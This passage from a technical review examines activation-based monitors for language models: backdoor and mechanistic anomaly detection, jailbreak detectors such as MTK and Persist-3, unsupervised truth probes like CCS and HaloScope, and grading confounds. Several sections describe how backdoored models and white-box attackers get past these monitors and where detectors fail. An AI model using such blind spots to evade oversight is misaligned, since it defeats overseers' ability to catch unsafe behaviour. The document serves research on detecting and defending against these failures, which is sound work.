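Conversely, a monitor can miss a failure that has become normal for the model. Min and colleagues trained one Llama-3 model with a backdoor that produced the planted behaviour even without a trigger. Clean and triggered inputs looked much the same, and 77% of the attacks got past the monitor. They left this model out of their main average on the grounds that the backdoor wasn't hidden. Ordinary misconceptions can pose the same problem. The model that kept answering "the Detroit Red Wings" may have recalled that answer the same way it recalls true facts, so its activations need not have been unusual.

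Novelty can still be a useful sign of error if a model makes more mistakes on unfamiliar questions. For example, if 100 of 1,000 questions are unfamiliar, and the model gets 30% of those and 5% of the rest wrong, it makes 75 errors. A monitor that detected unfamiliar questions perfectly would catch 30 errors, miss 45 and raise 70 false alarms. Its AUROC would be 1 for detecting novelty but only 0.66 for detecting errors.

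Some scores are meant to distinguish novelty that matters from novelty that doesn't. *Token-Level Density-Based Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Eliciting Truthfulness of Large Language Models* (2025) describes the relative Mahalanobis distance, which also accounts for the distance from a large collection of general text, so that merely rare text doesn't score so highly. Johnston and colleagues dropped a simplified version after it did worse than the plain distance in preliminary tests. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) describes other methods, which combine a ranking by distance with a ranking by output probabilities. This could help with errors on familiar questions, but only if the output probabilities reflect uncertainty.

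Better detection of unusual mechanisms wouldn't close the gap either. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) return to Christiano's original question of whether the trusted examples can explain an output. They make many small changes to the model's weights and record how each change affects the probability of the model's output on the new input and on the trusted examples. If these probabilities rise and fall together, the outputs probably depend on the same parts of the model. If they don't, the monitor raises an alarm.

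This method had an AUROC of at least 0.98 across several kinds of backdoor in language models, even for models trained to make their activations look normal. In preliminary tests on image classifiers, it also flagged pictures unlike those in the training data. A classifier can label some of those pictures correctly, and flagging them would be a false alarm for anyone looking for errors.

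## Can activation statistics predict that a jailbreak will succeed?

A backdoor trigger produces the planted behaviour, so detecting the trigger comes close to predicting the behaviour. Detecting a jailbreak prompt is a weaker predictor of what the model will do, because the model may still refuse.

Papers on jailbreak detection often merge three targets: whether a request is harmful, as when someone asks outright for help with a crime; whether a prompt is a jailbreak attack; and whether the attack succeeds, meaning that the model complies. *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (Qian, Cui and colleagues, 2026) replayed recorded attacks on Llama-2-7B-chat, an old Meta model. Of the 29,200 prompts, some of them repeats, only 1,729 (about 6%) had succeeded.

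A fair test of whether a statistic predicts jailbreak success has to compare successful attacks with failed ones. Suppose a test has 100 harmless prompts and 100 attacks, six of which succeed, and a monitor ranks every attack above every harmless prompt but orders the attacks at random. Its AUROC is 1 for detecting attacks and 0.5 for telling successful attacks from failed ones. If the test compares the six successes with everything else, including the harmless prompts, the AUROC is about 0.76, although the monitor has no information about which attacks work. Most of the work below compares attacks or harmful requests with harmless prompts.

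### A prompt's path as a list of ranks

In *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) start from the idea that a jailbreak's hidden states lie near those of plainly harmful requests up to the middle layers, because the jailbreak contains such a request. In later layers, on this account, the hidden states drift toward those of harmless prompts, and the model answers instead of refusing. Their detector, MTK, looks for prompts whose hidden states change from layer to layer in ways unlike those of harmless prompts.

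MTK uses a reference bank of 800 harmless prompts and 800 plainly harmful requests, with no jailbreaks. At each layer, it takes the hidden state of a new prompt's last token and sorts all 1,600 reference prompts by distance from that state. It then averages the ranks of the ten nearest harmless prompts.

A smaller bank shows how this works. Suppose there are three harmless and three harmful prompts, and we average the ranks of the two nearest harmless ones:

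| Layer | Reference prompts, nearest first | Ranks of the two nearest harmless | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | harmless, harmful, harmless, … | 1 and 3 | 2 |
| Middle | harmful, harmful, harmful, harmless, harmless, … | 4 and 5 | 4.5 |
| Late | harmless, harmless, … | 1 and 2 | 1.5 |

The prompt's path is the list (2, 4.5, 1.5). In the full-sized bank, the lowest possible value is 5.5, the average of ranks 1 to 10. If the 100 nearest entries were harmful requests and the next ten were harmless prompts, the value would be 105.5.

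MTK then fits an isolation forest to the lists of harmless prompts. Each tree in the forest picks a layer at random, cuts the range of values there at a random point, and keeps splitting the resulting groups in the same way. An unusual list tends to end up alone after only a few splits. The usual score is

$$s(x) = 2^{-\bar h(x)/c}$$

where $\bar h(x)$ is the average number of splits needed to isolate $x$ over all the trees, and $c$ is the average expected for a sample of that size. MTK uses 500 trees with up to 512 prompts each, which makes $c$ about 11.6. A list that takes 11.6 splits scores 0.5, and one that takes four scores 0.79.

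The operator sets the threshold by choosing an acceptable false-alarm rate. For a rate of 5% and 200 harmless prompts, the threshold is the score that ten of the prompts exceed. This method requires no attack prompts, but the rate will hold only for new harmless prompts that resemble those 200.

The forest and the threshold therefore depend on harmless prompts alone, but the ranks also depend on harmful requests. If the bank contained only harmless prompts, the ten nearest would always have ranks 1 to 10, and every prompt would get 5.5 at every layer. The ranks reflect how many harmful requests lie closer to a prompt than the harmless prompts do, so a plain harmful request should score high too, even if the model refuses it. Zhang and colleagues want to catch such requests as well, but their tests measure whether a prompt is an attack.

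### How well the ranks detect attacks

Zhang and colleagues tested MTK on ten kinds of attack and four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Its average AUROC was between 0.92 and 0.95, depending on the model, and it beat seven other detectors in 31 of the 40 combinations of attack and model. Its lowest single result was 0.84. SelfDefend, which has a separate language model judge the prompt, averaged about 0.85.

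The share of attacks MTK catches depends heavily on the false-alarm rate. On GCG, a common automated attack, it caught 93% at a 5% false-alarm rate, 74% at 1% and only 19% at 0.1%.

Zhang and colleagues also tested harmless prompts that sound harmful, such as "What is Harry Potter's criminal history?" With the threshold set for 5% false alarms on ordinary prompts, MTK flagged 2% of these, while SelfDefend flagged 55%. MTK's rate is low partly because a quarter of its harmless reference prompts come from OR-Bench, the same benchmark as the test prompts, and Zhang and colleagues kept only prompts that the model hadn't refused. When they added such prompts to the other detectors' training data, false alarms fell, but most of those detectors also caught fewer attacks. So the extra data doesn't explain all of MTK's advantage.

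In a harder test, the attacker had full access to the detector and tried to evade it. MTK caught 76% of the attacker's prompts on Llama-2 and 85% on Vicuna-7B, while four earlier detectors caught between 0% and 28%. On Llama-2, 72% of the attacks succeeded. Zhang and colleagues multiply this rate by the 24% miss rate and report that 17% of attacks both succeeded and escaped detection.

That product is correct only if MTK catches successful attacks as often as it catches attacks in general. The share would be 24% if every missed attack had succeeded, and could be close to zero if most of the missed attacks had failed. MTK's premise is that attacks get answered because they drift toward harmless prompts in the later layers. If so, the most successful attacks should look the most harmless there, which is a reason to worry about the higher figure.

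### Detectors trained on known attacks

FrameShield also ends in an anomaly score, but training shapes the representation it scores. Farzam, Behabahani and colleagues (2026), in *Hiding in Plain Text*, separate a prompt's goal, which is what it asks for, from its framing, which is how it presents the request. They suppose that a model complies when

$$\omega(F)^\top (r_T - b_T) > U$$

Here $r_T$ and $b_T$ list the rewards and penalties of carrying out the task $T$, $\omega(F)$ is the weight that the framing $F$ gives to each consideration, and $U$ is a learned threshold.

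Suppose a harmful task scores 4 for usefulness and −6 for harm, and $U$ is zero. With both weights at 0.5, the total is −1 and the model refuses. If the framing shifts the weights to 0.8 for usefulness and 0.2 for harm, the total is 2 and the model complies. An equally useful task with no harm totals 3.2 under the same framing, and the model's answer is unobjectionable.

To isolate the framing, Farzam and colleagues train a small module that splits a hidden state into a goal vector and a framing vector. They train it on pairs of prompts that share a goal but differ in framing, and on pairs that share a framing but differ in goal. Training pulls the two prompts' goal vectors together when they share a goal, and their framing vectors together when they share a framing. It also discourages a prompt's goal and framing vectors from pointing the same way, and requires that the two together can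 reconstruct the original hidden state. FrameShield then checks the framing vector for anomalies.

Farzam and colleagues call the training self-supervised, but they had to know which prompts shared a goal or a framing, and they built the pairs from existing collections of jailbreaks and harmless prompts. They report that FrameShield improves detection across several families of models. It is designed to detect a particular kind of attack, not to predict whether the attack will succeed. By their account, success depends on both the goal and the framing, so a score based mainly on framing isn't enough to determine it.

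*Exposing the Ghost in the Transformer* (Zhou et al., 2025) trains a supervised probe, called Hidden State Forensics, on 400 ordinary instructions and 400 attack prompts, 100 from each of four sources. One version uses the activations from selected layers, and the other uses only the number of activations in each layer that exceed a cut-off. Attacks do not consistently raise or lower this number. In one attention layer of Llama-2, attacks activated 13.2 times as many neurons as ordinary instructions did, while in another, ordinary instructions activated up to 11.6 times as many as attacks.

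The version that uses full activations classified between 95% and 100% of the test prompts correctly for every source and all four models. But the test attacks came from the same four sources as the training attacks, and one source builds its prompts on a fixed template, which a classifier can learn to recognise. The harmless prompts were everyday instructions, so these results don't show whether the classifier would flag an innocent question about crime. Zhou and colleagues trained separate classifiers of the same kind on hallucinations, and these averaged only 83%, perhaps because attack prompts are easier to tell apart from other text.

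### The trend of uncertainty over a prompt

Another approach tracks the model's uncertainty as it processes the prompt. *What Intermediate Layers Know* (Nikolenko, Papucci and colleagues, 2026) uses the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to a hidden state from an earlier layer to get next-token probabilities. The entropy of these probabilities measures the uncertainty at that layer, and computing it for each token of the prompt gives a series of entropies.

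Suppose the series is 5, 4, 4.5, 3. Its mean is 4.125. Kendall's τ, a measure of trend, compares every pair of values. Five of the six pairs fall and one rises, so τ is (1 − 5)/6, or −0.67. Reversing the series leaves the mean and the variance unchanged but changes τ to +0.67. Monotonicity, a simpler measure, is the share of steps between consecutive values that go in a chosen direction. Two of the three steps go down, so downward monotonicity is 0.67.

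The next table gives AUROCs for separating harmful requests (AdvBench) from ordinary conversation (UltraChat) at a layer about two-thirds of the way through each model.

| Model | Mean entropy | Kendall's τ | Monotonicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.67 | 0.79 | 0.97 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| Gemma-7B | 0.62 | 0.81 | 0.74 |

Nikolenko and colleagues conclude that averages and variances carry little signal and that the trend carries much more. The table supports a weaker version of this, since the mean does better than τ on Qwen, although its performance varies much more between models. The choice of layer matters much more for τ on Gemma than on Qwen. Averaged over six pairs of datasets, τ's AUROC falls from 0.80 at the chosen layer to 0.46 at the last on Gemma, but only from 0.75 to 0.74 on Qwen.

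The direction of the trend also varies by model. Harmful requests are associated with falling entropy in Llama and Qwen but rising entropy in Gemma. Nikolenko and colleagues use held-out data to set the direction for each model, so the method needs some labels even though it involves no training.

Although the paper is about jailbreaks, it measures whether a request is harmful. Nikolenko and colleagues didn't check whether the models complied, which they say was outside their scope. The Llama and Gemma models were base versions, without the later training that teaches a model to refuse, so they had few safeguards for a jailbreak to get around.

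Even as a sign of harm, the trend is unreliable. When the harmless prompts came from JailbreakBench, where they resemble harmful ones, the average AUROC of monotonicity fell to 0.35 on Llama and Qwen and 0.44 on Gemma. In one comparison on Llama it was 0.09. Nikolenko and colleagues attribute this to overlap between the two groups, but overlap alone would bring the AUROC to about 0.5. At 0.09, the score still separates the groups well, but harmless prompts usually score higher than harmful ones. The score probably reflects some feature of how the prompts are written that happened to correlate with harm in the main tests.

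### What the last token misses

MTK reads only the last token of a prompt, as do many supervised probes. In *Before the Last Token*, Doda (2026) tested what this can miss. He trained probes on the last token's hidden state, using plain harmful requests and harmless prompts, then tried them on harmful requests inside jailbreak templates. The table shows the percentage of prompts the probes flagged. XSTest consists of harmless prompts that sound unsafe.

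| Model | Plain harmful requests | Same kind of request in a jailbreak | Harmless prompts (XSTest) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 95 | 72 | 23 |
| Mistral-7B | 95 | 87 | 33 |
| OLMo3-7B | 95 | 64 | 36 |

Lowering the threshold would catch more jailbreaks but flag even more harmless prompts. Giving the probe more capacity didn't reliably help.

Doda then applied the same probes to every token. He found the original request word for word in 279 of the 696 missed jailbreaks. In all 279, the probe gave a high score somewhere within the request, but the score had dropped by the last token. For Llama, the score averaged 0.998 at its highest point in the request and 0.17 at the last token.

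Scoring each prompt by its highest-scoring token flagged every jailbreak, but it also flagged every harmless XSTest prompt. A high score on the harmful words is therefore weak evidence that the probe detected the harm.

Doda got better results from the whole sequence. He compressed each hidden state to 64 numbers and fitted two hidden Markov models, one to harmful requests and one to harmless prompts. Each describes a sequence as moving between two unseen states that tend to produce different hidden states. For a sequence $z$ of $T$ tokens, the score is

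$$s = \frac{\ln P_1(z) - \ln P_0(z)}{T}$$

where $P_1(z)$ and $P_0(z)$ are the probability densities that the harmful and harmless models assign to the sequence. The score is positive if the sequence fits the harmful model better. With a threshold set on the plain training prompts, this flagged 97% to 98% of jailbreaks and between 6% and 15% of XSTest prompts, so it improved on the last-token probe in both respects. It needs labels for harmful and harmless requests but no examples of attacks. What it detects is a harmful request inside an attack, whether or not the model would go on to comply.

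### Noticing a new source of attacks

Qian and colleagues ask a different question, namely whether a stream of attacks comes from a method that the defender has already seen. For each known method $k$, they measure how far a new prompt's hidden state lies from that method's examples, using the Mahalanobis distance. They then compare this distance, $S_k(x)$, with the distances $R_{k,i}$ of $n_k$ examples kept aside for calibration:

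$$p_k(x) = \frac{1 + \#\{i : R_{k,i} \ge S_k(x)\}}{n_k + 1}$$

If 4 of 99 calibration prompts are at least as far away as the new one, the new prompt's conformal p-value is 5/100, or 0.05. This measures how typical the prompt is of one known attack method, not the probability that it is an attack or that the attack will succeed.

A single small p-value means little, because 5% of prompts from a known method will have a p-value of 0.05 or less. The detector, Persist-3, therefore averages $-\ln p_k$ over the last ten prompts for each known method and takes the smallest of these averages. A high value means that the recent prompts fit none of the known methods well. Persist-3 raises an alarm only if this value stays above a threshold, 2.39 in one set of tests, for three steps in a row.

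If the p-values are uniform and independent, a single prompt from a known method scores above 2.39 about 9% of the time, while the average over ten prompts does so about 0.05% of the time. However, averaging delays the alarm, so several attacks may get through first.

Qian and colleagues held out each of eleven attack methods in turn, across four models. In streams of 1,000 prompts, Persist-3 detected 46% of switches to an unseen method. It raised no false alarms on 1,835 streams from a single known method. A version that accumulates evidence over the whole stream detected 65% of switches. Methods that resembled a known one were the hardest to detect.

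None of the streams contained prompts from ordinary users. A question about the weather is also unlike every known attack, so the test would count it as evidence of a new attack method. The test makes sense only for prompts already identified as attacks by other means.

### What happened to the attacks that succeeded

The most direct evidence about success comes from the replay with 1,729 successes, of which MTK alone flagged 682, or 39%. Zhang and colleagues reported a much higher rate for GCG, 93%, though the mix of attacks was different and the thresholds may have been too. In separate streams that moved between known attack methods, MTK flagged 62% of all prompts, most of which had presumably failed.

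If the two sets of streams contain similar prompts, MTK flags failed attacks more often than successful ones, the reverse of what a predictor of success should do. Part of the reason may be that one of the "attack methods" is to make the harmful request directly. MTK should flag such requests, and the model usually refuses them. The pattern would also fit the concern that successful attacks look more harmless in the later layers. Prompt Guard 2, a classifier that reads only the prompt's text, flagged both groups at similar rates, 29% of the successes and 31% of the prompts in the other streams.

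Adding Persist-3 to MTK raised the number of successful attacks stopped from 682 to 845, assuming that a flagged prompt never gets a harmful answer. Stopping the extra 163 took 2,240 more interventions, so only about 7% of those interventions stopped a successful attack. About 6% of all prompts in these streams succeeded, so the alarm was hardly better than chance at picking out the successful ones. Qian and colleagues point out that any additional trigger can only increase the number of attacks stopped. To show that theirs is worth adding, they would need to compare it with other triggers under the same limit on alarms, which they haven't yet done.

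## What can be learned from a pile of unlabelled answers, some right and some wrong?

Even MTK, which needs no examples of attacks, starts from prompts that someone has sorted into harmless and harmful. A model in use produces a pile of answers that nobody has checked. If right and wrong answers produce different patterns in the hidden states, a method might separate them without labels. But the answers can also be grouped by topic, wording or length, so each method needs an assumption to identify the split between right and wrong.

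### A statement and its negation

Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS) replaces labels with the logical rule that exactly one of a statement and its negation is true. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) proposed it in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* as a way to answer yes-no questions from a model's hidden states. If the answer from the hidden states differed from the one the model gave, that would be a sign of error.

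CCS writes out both answers to each question, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", and takes the hidden state of the last token of each. The most obvious difference between the two is the last word. To remove it, CCS subtracts the average "Yes" hidden state from every "Yes" version and the average "No" hidden state from every "No" version. A linear probe then gives each version a probability of being true, $p^+$ and $p^-$, and training minimises the average of

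$$\big[p^+ - (1-p^-)\big]^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2$$

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe that always gave 0.5 would also make it zero, so the second term pushes the smaller probability towards zero. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while 0.5 and 0.5 give a loss of 0.25.

The loss is zero for both (1, 0) and (0, 1), so it doesn't determine which end of the scale means "true". Burns and colleagues chose the end that gave the higher accuracy on the test set, though they also sketched a way to decide without labels.

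Averaged over five models and ten datasets, CCS answered 71.2% of questions correctly. The models' own answers, adjusted to give both options equally often, were right 67.2% of the time, and a probe trained on real labels reached 83.7%. When the prompt began with wrongly answered questions, the accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS on its hidden states went from 82.1% to 83.8%. Probes trained on one task often worked on quite different ones, which suggested that the models had a general representation of truth.

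A simpler method did almost as well. It takes the difference between the two hidden states for each question, finds the direction in which these differences vary most (the first principal component), and classifies each question by which side of zero its difference falls on along that direction. This method classified 70.1% of questions correctly without using the rule of logic, so most of the accuracy seems to come from pairing the statements and very little from the loss.

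### Bananas, sheds and Alice

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the loss can't single out truth. Take any yes-or-no feature $h(q)$ of a question, such as whether it has an even number of letters, and set

$$p^+ = h(q), \qquad p^- = 1 - h(q)$$

One of the two probabilities is always 1 and the other is always 0, so the loss is zero. A probe that counted letters would therefore score as well as one that identified the correct answers.

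The proof shows that such probes exist, but not that training would find one. A linear probe also couldn't use a direction in the hidden states that represents the feature alone, because the feature would be the same in both versions of a question and would shift both probabilities the same way. The probe needs a direction that depends on the combination of the feature and the answer.

The experiments showed that real models contain such directions. Farquhar and colleagues gave Chinchilla-70B, a DeepMind model, pairs of prompts, one calling a movie review positive and the other calling it negative. On ordinary prompts, CCS and two other unsupervised methods recovered the review's sentiment well. The researchers then added the word "Banana" to a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the other half. Accuracy on sentiment fell to chance, 50%. The other two methods sorted the reviews by the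 added word instead, and so did many of the 50 CCS probes, which differed only in their random starting values.

A more natural distraction had the same effect. When the prompt included a randomly chosen opinion from someone called Alice about whether the review was positive or negative, the methods recovered her opinion instead of the review's sentiment. The probes could have done this without representing her beliefs, by detecting whether the word given as her opinion matched the last word of the prompt.

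In another test, the prompt showed Alice identifying the topics of other texts but didn't state her opinion of the text in question. Her answers were correct except on texts about companies, where she always answered wrongly because she disliked capitalism. On new texts about companies, almost half of the CCS probes gave the wrong answer, as Alice would have, but they did well on other topics. The other two methods mostly stayed accurate.

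A probe trained on real labels worked well in all these experiments, so the hidden states still contained the right answers. The unsupervised methods missed them because something else was more prominent. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) points out that CCS's first step, subtracting the averages, removes the most prominent difference between the two versions, which is their wording, but the next most prominent difference may not be knowledge either.

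Farquhar and colleagues doubt that the features that behave like truth are few enough for researchers to list them all and pick the right one. A model trained to predict internet text benefits from representing what many people and groups believe, and each of those sets of beliefs can be as consistent as the truth.

### Treating the extremes as hallucinations

Du and colleagues designed HaloScope for free-form answers, which have no ready-made negation. They assume that most answers are true and that hallucinations lie far from the average along a few main directions.

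HaloScope takes one hidden state $f_i$ from each answer, subtracts the average of all of them, and puts the results in the rows of a matrix $F$. It then computes the singular value decomposition $F = U\Sigma V^\top$. The columns $v_j$ of $V$ are perpendicular directions, starting with the one along which the answers vary most, and the singular value $\sigma_j$ measures how much they vary along each. An answer's score is

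$$\zeta_i = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} \sigma_j\,(f_i^\top v_j)^2$$

Answers that score above a threshold $T$ get the pseudo-label "hallucination", and the rest get "true". A small neural network learns from these pseudo-labels and then scores new answers.

The assumption that most answers are true matters a great deal. Suppose that, along a single direction, all true answers are at 0 and all hallucinations are at 10. The average depends on how common hallucinations are, and so do the distances from it:

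| Share of hallucinations | Average | Squared distance of true answers | Squared distance of hallucinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 | 1 | 81 |
| 50% | 5 | 25 | 25 |
| 70% | 7 | 49 | 9 |

When 10% of the answers are hallucinations, the score separates them perfectly from the true answers. At 50%, it can't separate the two groups, and at 70% it labels the true answers as hallucinations. The hidden states are the same in all three cases, so which group the score labels as hallucinations depends on how often the model is wrong.

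HaloScope uses labelled validation examples to choose its settings. This offers some protection, since it can lead to settings where the extremes really are hallucinations. But it also means that labels help to test an assumption that was meant to make them unnecessary.

On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions, HaloScope had an AUROC of 0.786 with Llama-2-7B-chat, compared with 0.52 for EigenScore and 0.68 for a version of CCS trained on the model's own answers. A classifier trained on true labels for all 512 answers in the pile had 0.810, and Du and colleagues emphasise how close HaloScope came to it. That gap is too small to interpret, because HaloScope's AUROC was 0.755 with 500 unlabelled answers instead of 512, and 0.764 with a different random split of the data. Comparing HaloScope with a classifier trained on the 100 validation labels alone would show how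 much the unlabelled answers add, but that comparison is missing.

Li and colleagues later got AUROCs between 0.51 and 0.70 for HaloScope, depending on the task and model. Hussain and Kantarcioglu found it close to chance on most datasets, but their version scores reconstruction error, the part of a hidden state that lies outside the main directions, which is nearly the opposite of the published score.

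### When wrong pseudo-labels do no harm

It may seem odd to train a classifier on guesses, but some wrong guesses do little damage. Suppose the pseudo-labels call a share $a$ of true answers hallucinations and miss a share $b$ of the real ones, and that these mistakes are otherwise random. If answers with a certain hidden state have a chance $\eta$ of being hallucinations, their chance of getting the pseudo-label "hallucination" is

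$$a + (1-a-b)\,\eta$$

With $a = 0.1$ and $b = 0.3$, true chances of 0.2 and 0.9 become 0.22 and 0.64. These values are wrong, but they stay in the correct order, as they will whenever $a + b$ is below 1. With enough data, a classifier trained on such pseudo-labels would therefore rank answers as well as one trained on real labels.

HaloScope doesn't meet this condition, because it calculates its pseudo-labels from the same hidden states that the classifier receives. The mistakes in the pseudo-labels therefore follow a pattern the classifier can learn, and a perfect learner would just reproduce the threshold rule. On Llama-2-7B-chat, the classifier still did better than the raw score on all four datasets. This improvement must come from not fitting the pseudo-labels exactly, perhaps because the network learns a smoother rule.

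### Letting Wikipedia supply the answers

MIND gets its pseudo-labels from outside the model. In *Unsupervised Real-Time Hallucination Detection*, Su, Wang and colleagues (2024) cut Wikipedia articles off just before a name or other entity and had the model continue the text. If an article says that someone was born in Vienna, the model gets the text up to "born in". Its continuation counts as correct if it starts with "Vienna", and as a hallucination if it starts differently and doesn't mention Vienna in its first sentence.

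MIND treats any departure from the Wikipedia article as a hallucination. This is often wrong, since "born in 1912" might be true even if the article doesn't say it. But unlike pseudo-labels based on uncertainty, this method still records a hallucination if the model confidently writes "Salzburg" every time. Wikipedia in effect serves as an answer key, so "unsupervised" here means only that nobody annotated the training examples by hand.

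MIND trains a small neural network on the last token's hidden state at the last layer. To test it, Su and colleagues had people check more than 3,000 sentences written by six models. MIND's scores correlated with the human labels at 0.43 to 0.52, depending on the model, compared with 0.31 to 0.41 for the best competitor, a version of SelfCheckGPT that checks an answer against other sampled answers. SelfCheckGPT also took about ten times as long as writing the answer, while MIND took 3% as long.

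The human labels make this a better test than one based on more pseudo-labels. However, the test passages were also continuations of Wikipedia articles, drawn from the same collection as the training articles but without overlap, so the results don't show how well MIND works on ordinary questions. MIND also did worse when another model wrote its training texts. For Llama-2-7B-chat, using texts written by OPT instead of by Llama itself lowered the correlation from 0.49 to 0.24.

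### Learning to imitate uncertainty

Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, assume that a model's uncertainty can stand in for error. For each training question, they sample ten answers and group those with the same meaning, using a separate language model to check whether each answer implies the other. If $p_c$ is the share of answers in group $c$, the semantic entropy is

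$$H = -\sum_c p_c \ln p_c$$

Six answers of "Paris", three of "Rome" and one of "Naples" have a semantic entropy of 0.90 nats, and ten of "Paris" have zero. Kossen and colleagues choose the cut-off that best divides the training questions into high- and low-entropy groups, then train a linear probe to predict the group from the hidden state of a single answer. Only training requires ten samples per question.

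The probes predicted high or low entropy with AUROCs between about 0.7 and 0.95, and did nearly as well before the model had written anything. They also responded sensibly when the researchers added a passage containing the answer to TriviaQA questions. Llama-2-7B's accuracy rose from 26% to 78%, its average entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50, and the probe's estimates fell too. (The 26% is also a warning for HaloScope, because wrong answers were the majority.)

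On familiar tasks, the entropy probes predicted errors about as well as probes trained on correct and incorrect answers. On new tasks, the entropy probes' AUROC was on average 2 to 11 points higher, depending on the model. Kossen and colleagues suggest that uncertainty is a property of the model and so is easier to find in hidden states than correctness, which also depends on the outside world. But the entropy probes did not match semantic entropy computed from ten fresh samples.

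Some of the probe's mistakes in predicting errors come from its training target, semantic entropy. If a model answers "the Detroit Red Wings" ten times, the entropy is zero, and training teaches the probe to treat the hidden state as safe even if the answer is wrong. If a question has many correct answers, such as "Name a city in France", ten different correct ones give the highest possible entropy. These mistakes are systematic, so more training data won't average them out, and a probe that imitated semantic entropy more accurately would reproduce them more closely. The same problem affects Hussain and Kantarcioglu's uncertainty-based version of MIND.

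### The largest difference need not be truth

Truth can be hard to find in a mixed pile because the answers may differ more in other ways. Suppose half the answers are about sports and half about science, and half of each group are wrong. The two topics are 6 units apart along one direction, and right and wrong answers are 2 units apart along a perpendicular direction. The variance is $3^2 = 9$ along the topic direction and $1^2 = 1$ along the truth direction. A singular value decomposition therefore puts topic first, and a method that uses only the first direction cannot separate right answers from wrong ones. A probe trained with labels could use the second direction.

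CCS largely avoids this problem because both versions of a question have the same topic. HaloScope has no second version to compare with, so differences in topic stay in its main directions. This is a realistic concern, since Yeats and colleagues found that LLM-Check's hidden score varied more between subjects than between right and wrong answers.

MIND and the entropy probes, which don't look for the largest variation, can still learn any feature that happens to correlate with their pseudo-labels. On BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions, the entropy probe for Llama-2-7B did very well even in early layers. Kossen and colleagues think it was probably detecting yes-no questions, which have lower entropy because they have so few possible answers.

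The banana test can expose some of these failures without truth labels, because the researchers know which word they added to each prompt. If a detector starts sorting answers by that word, it was following the most prominent feature. A detector that passes could still be following another prominent feature that was already in the data.

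## Do the scores track error, or answer length and position?

If a model's wrong answers tend to be longer than its right ones, a statistic that rises with length will seem to predict error even if it tracks only length.

Suppose a model gives 100 short answers, of which 20 are wrong, and 100 long ones, of which 80 are wrong. A statistic is 0 for every short answer and 1 for every long one. If we pick a wrong answer and a right one at random, the wrong one is long and the right one short in 64% of cases. In another 32% they have the same length, and AUROC counts these ties as half. The AUROC is therefore 0.80 overall, but only 0.5 among answers of the same length. Length here is a confound, a factor related to both the statistic and error that makes the statistic look more informative than it is.

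Length can also bias the grading. If the grader tends to mark long answers wrong, length will predict the labels even if it is unrelated to whether the answers are correct.

### Grading by word overlap

Many studies, including the one that introduced EigenScore, grade an answer by the longest sequence of words it shares with a reference answer, allowing gaps. If $P$ is the share of the answer's words in that sequence and $R$ is the share of the reference's words, the usual measure of overlap, ROUGE-L, is

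$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

*The Illusion of Progress* includes a question about when *Pride and Prejudice* was written. The reference answer is "1813", and the model answered "Pride and Prejudice was written by Jane Austen and published in 1813." The answer contains the whole reference, so $R$ is 1, but only one of its 12 words matches, so $P$ is 1/12. The overlap is 0.15, below the cut-off of 0.3, so this correct answer counts as a hallucination. With a one-word reference, a correct answer of $n$ words scores $2/(n+1)$, which falls below 0.3 at six words. The wrong answer "23 episodes" scores 0.5 against the reference "24 episodes" and counts as correct.

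Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues, several of whom also developed LapEigvals, measured how much this matters by grading answers both by word overlap and with a language model, GPT-4o-mini. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct answered about 11,600 questions from NQ-Open (real Google searches), TriviaQA and SQuAD, without any passages to consult. Each model gave one answer at a low temperature for grading, and ten at a higher temperature for the detectors that need several.

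They also had three people judge each of 200 Mistral answers to NQ-Open, chosen to include many cases where the two graders disagreed. Both graders caught 96% of the answers that people considered wrong. But of the answers that word overlap marked as hallucinations, only 40% were wrong, compared with 74% for the language model. (The paper's text at one point calls word overlap's precision high, which contradicts its own table.) Both precision figures would probably be higher on a random sample. But the graders still differ greatly on the full data, where word overlap marked 7.8% of Mistral's NQ-Open answers as correct and the language model marked 39.0%.

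The next table shows how the choice of grader changed the AUROCs for those answers.

| Score | Word overlap as grader | Language model as grader | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the answer | 0.934 | 0.634 | −0.300 |
| Effective rank | 0.925 | 0.678 | −0.247 |
| EigenScore | 0.873 | 0.669 | −0.204 |
| Perplexity | 0.852 | 0.584 | −0.268 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.836 | 0.729 | −0.107 |
| LLM-Check's hidden score | 0.628 | 0.508 | −0.120 |

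With word overlap as the grader, simply counting the tokens in an answer beat every detector in the table. Most of what the detectors seemed to achieve on this dataset could therefore have come from predicting which answers the grader would consider too long. (The paper describes the drop for perplexity as 45.9%, because it divides the change by the lower of the two values.)

The drops on Mistral are close to the worst case. On Llama, EigenScore's average over the three question sets fell by 0.077, while perplexity and semantic entropy rose by about 0.01. The drops on Mistral also shrank when the prompt included five sample questions with short answers. EigenScore's average drop was then 0.066 instead of 0.161, probably because Mistral's answers looked more like the reference answers.

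Janiak and colleagues also repeated sentences in Mistral's answers. With word overlap as the grader, one repetition raised the AUROC on NQ-Open from 0.852 to 0.935, and four raised it to 0.964. Repetition doesn't change whether an answer is correct, so the higher AUROC doesn't reflect better error detection.

Not all grading errors favour particular detectors. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, worked out what happens if the errors are unrelated to the score. Let $a$ be the share of answers graded correct that really are correct, and $b$ the share graded wrong that really are wrong. Their result simplifies to

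$$\text{measured AUROC} = 0.5 + (a+b-1)(\text{true AUROC} - 0.5)$$

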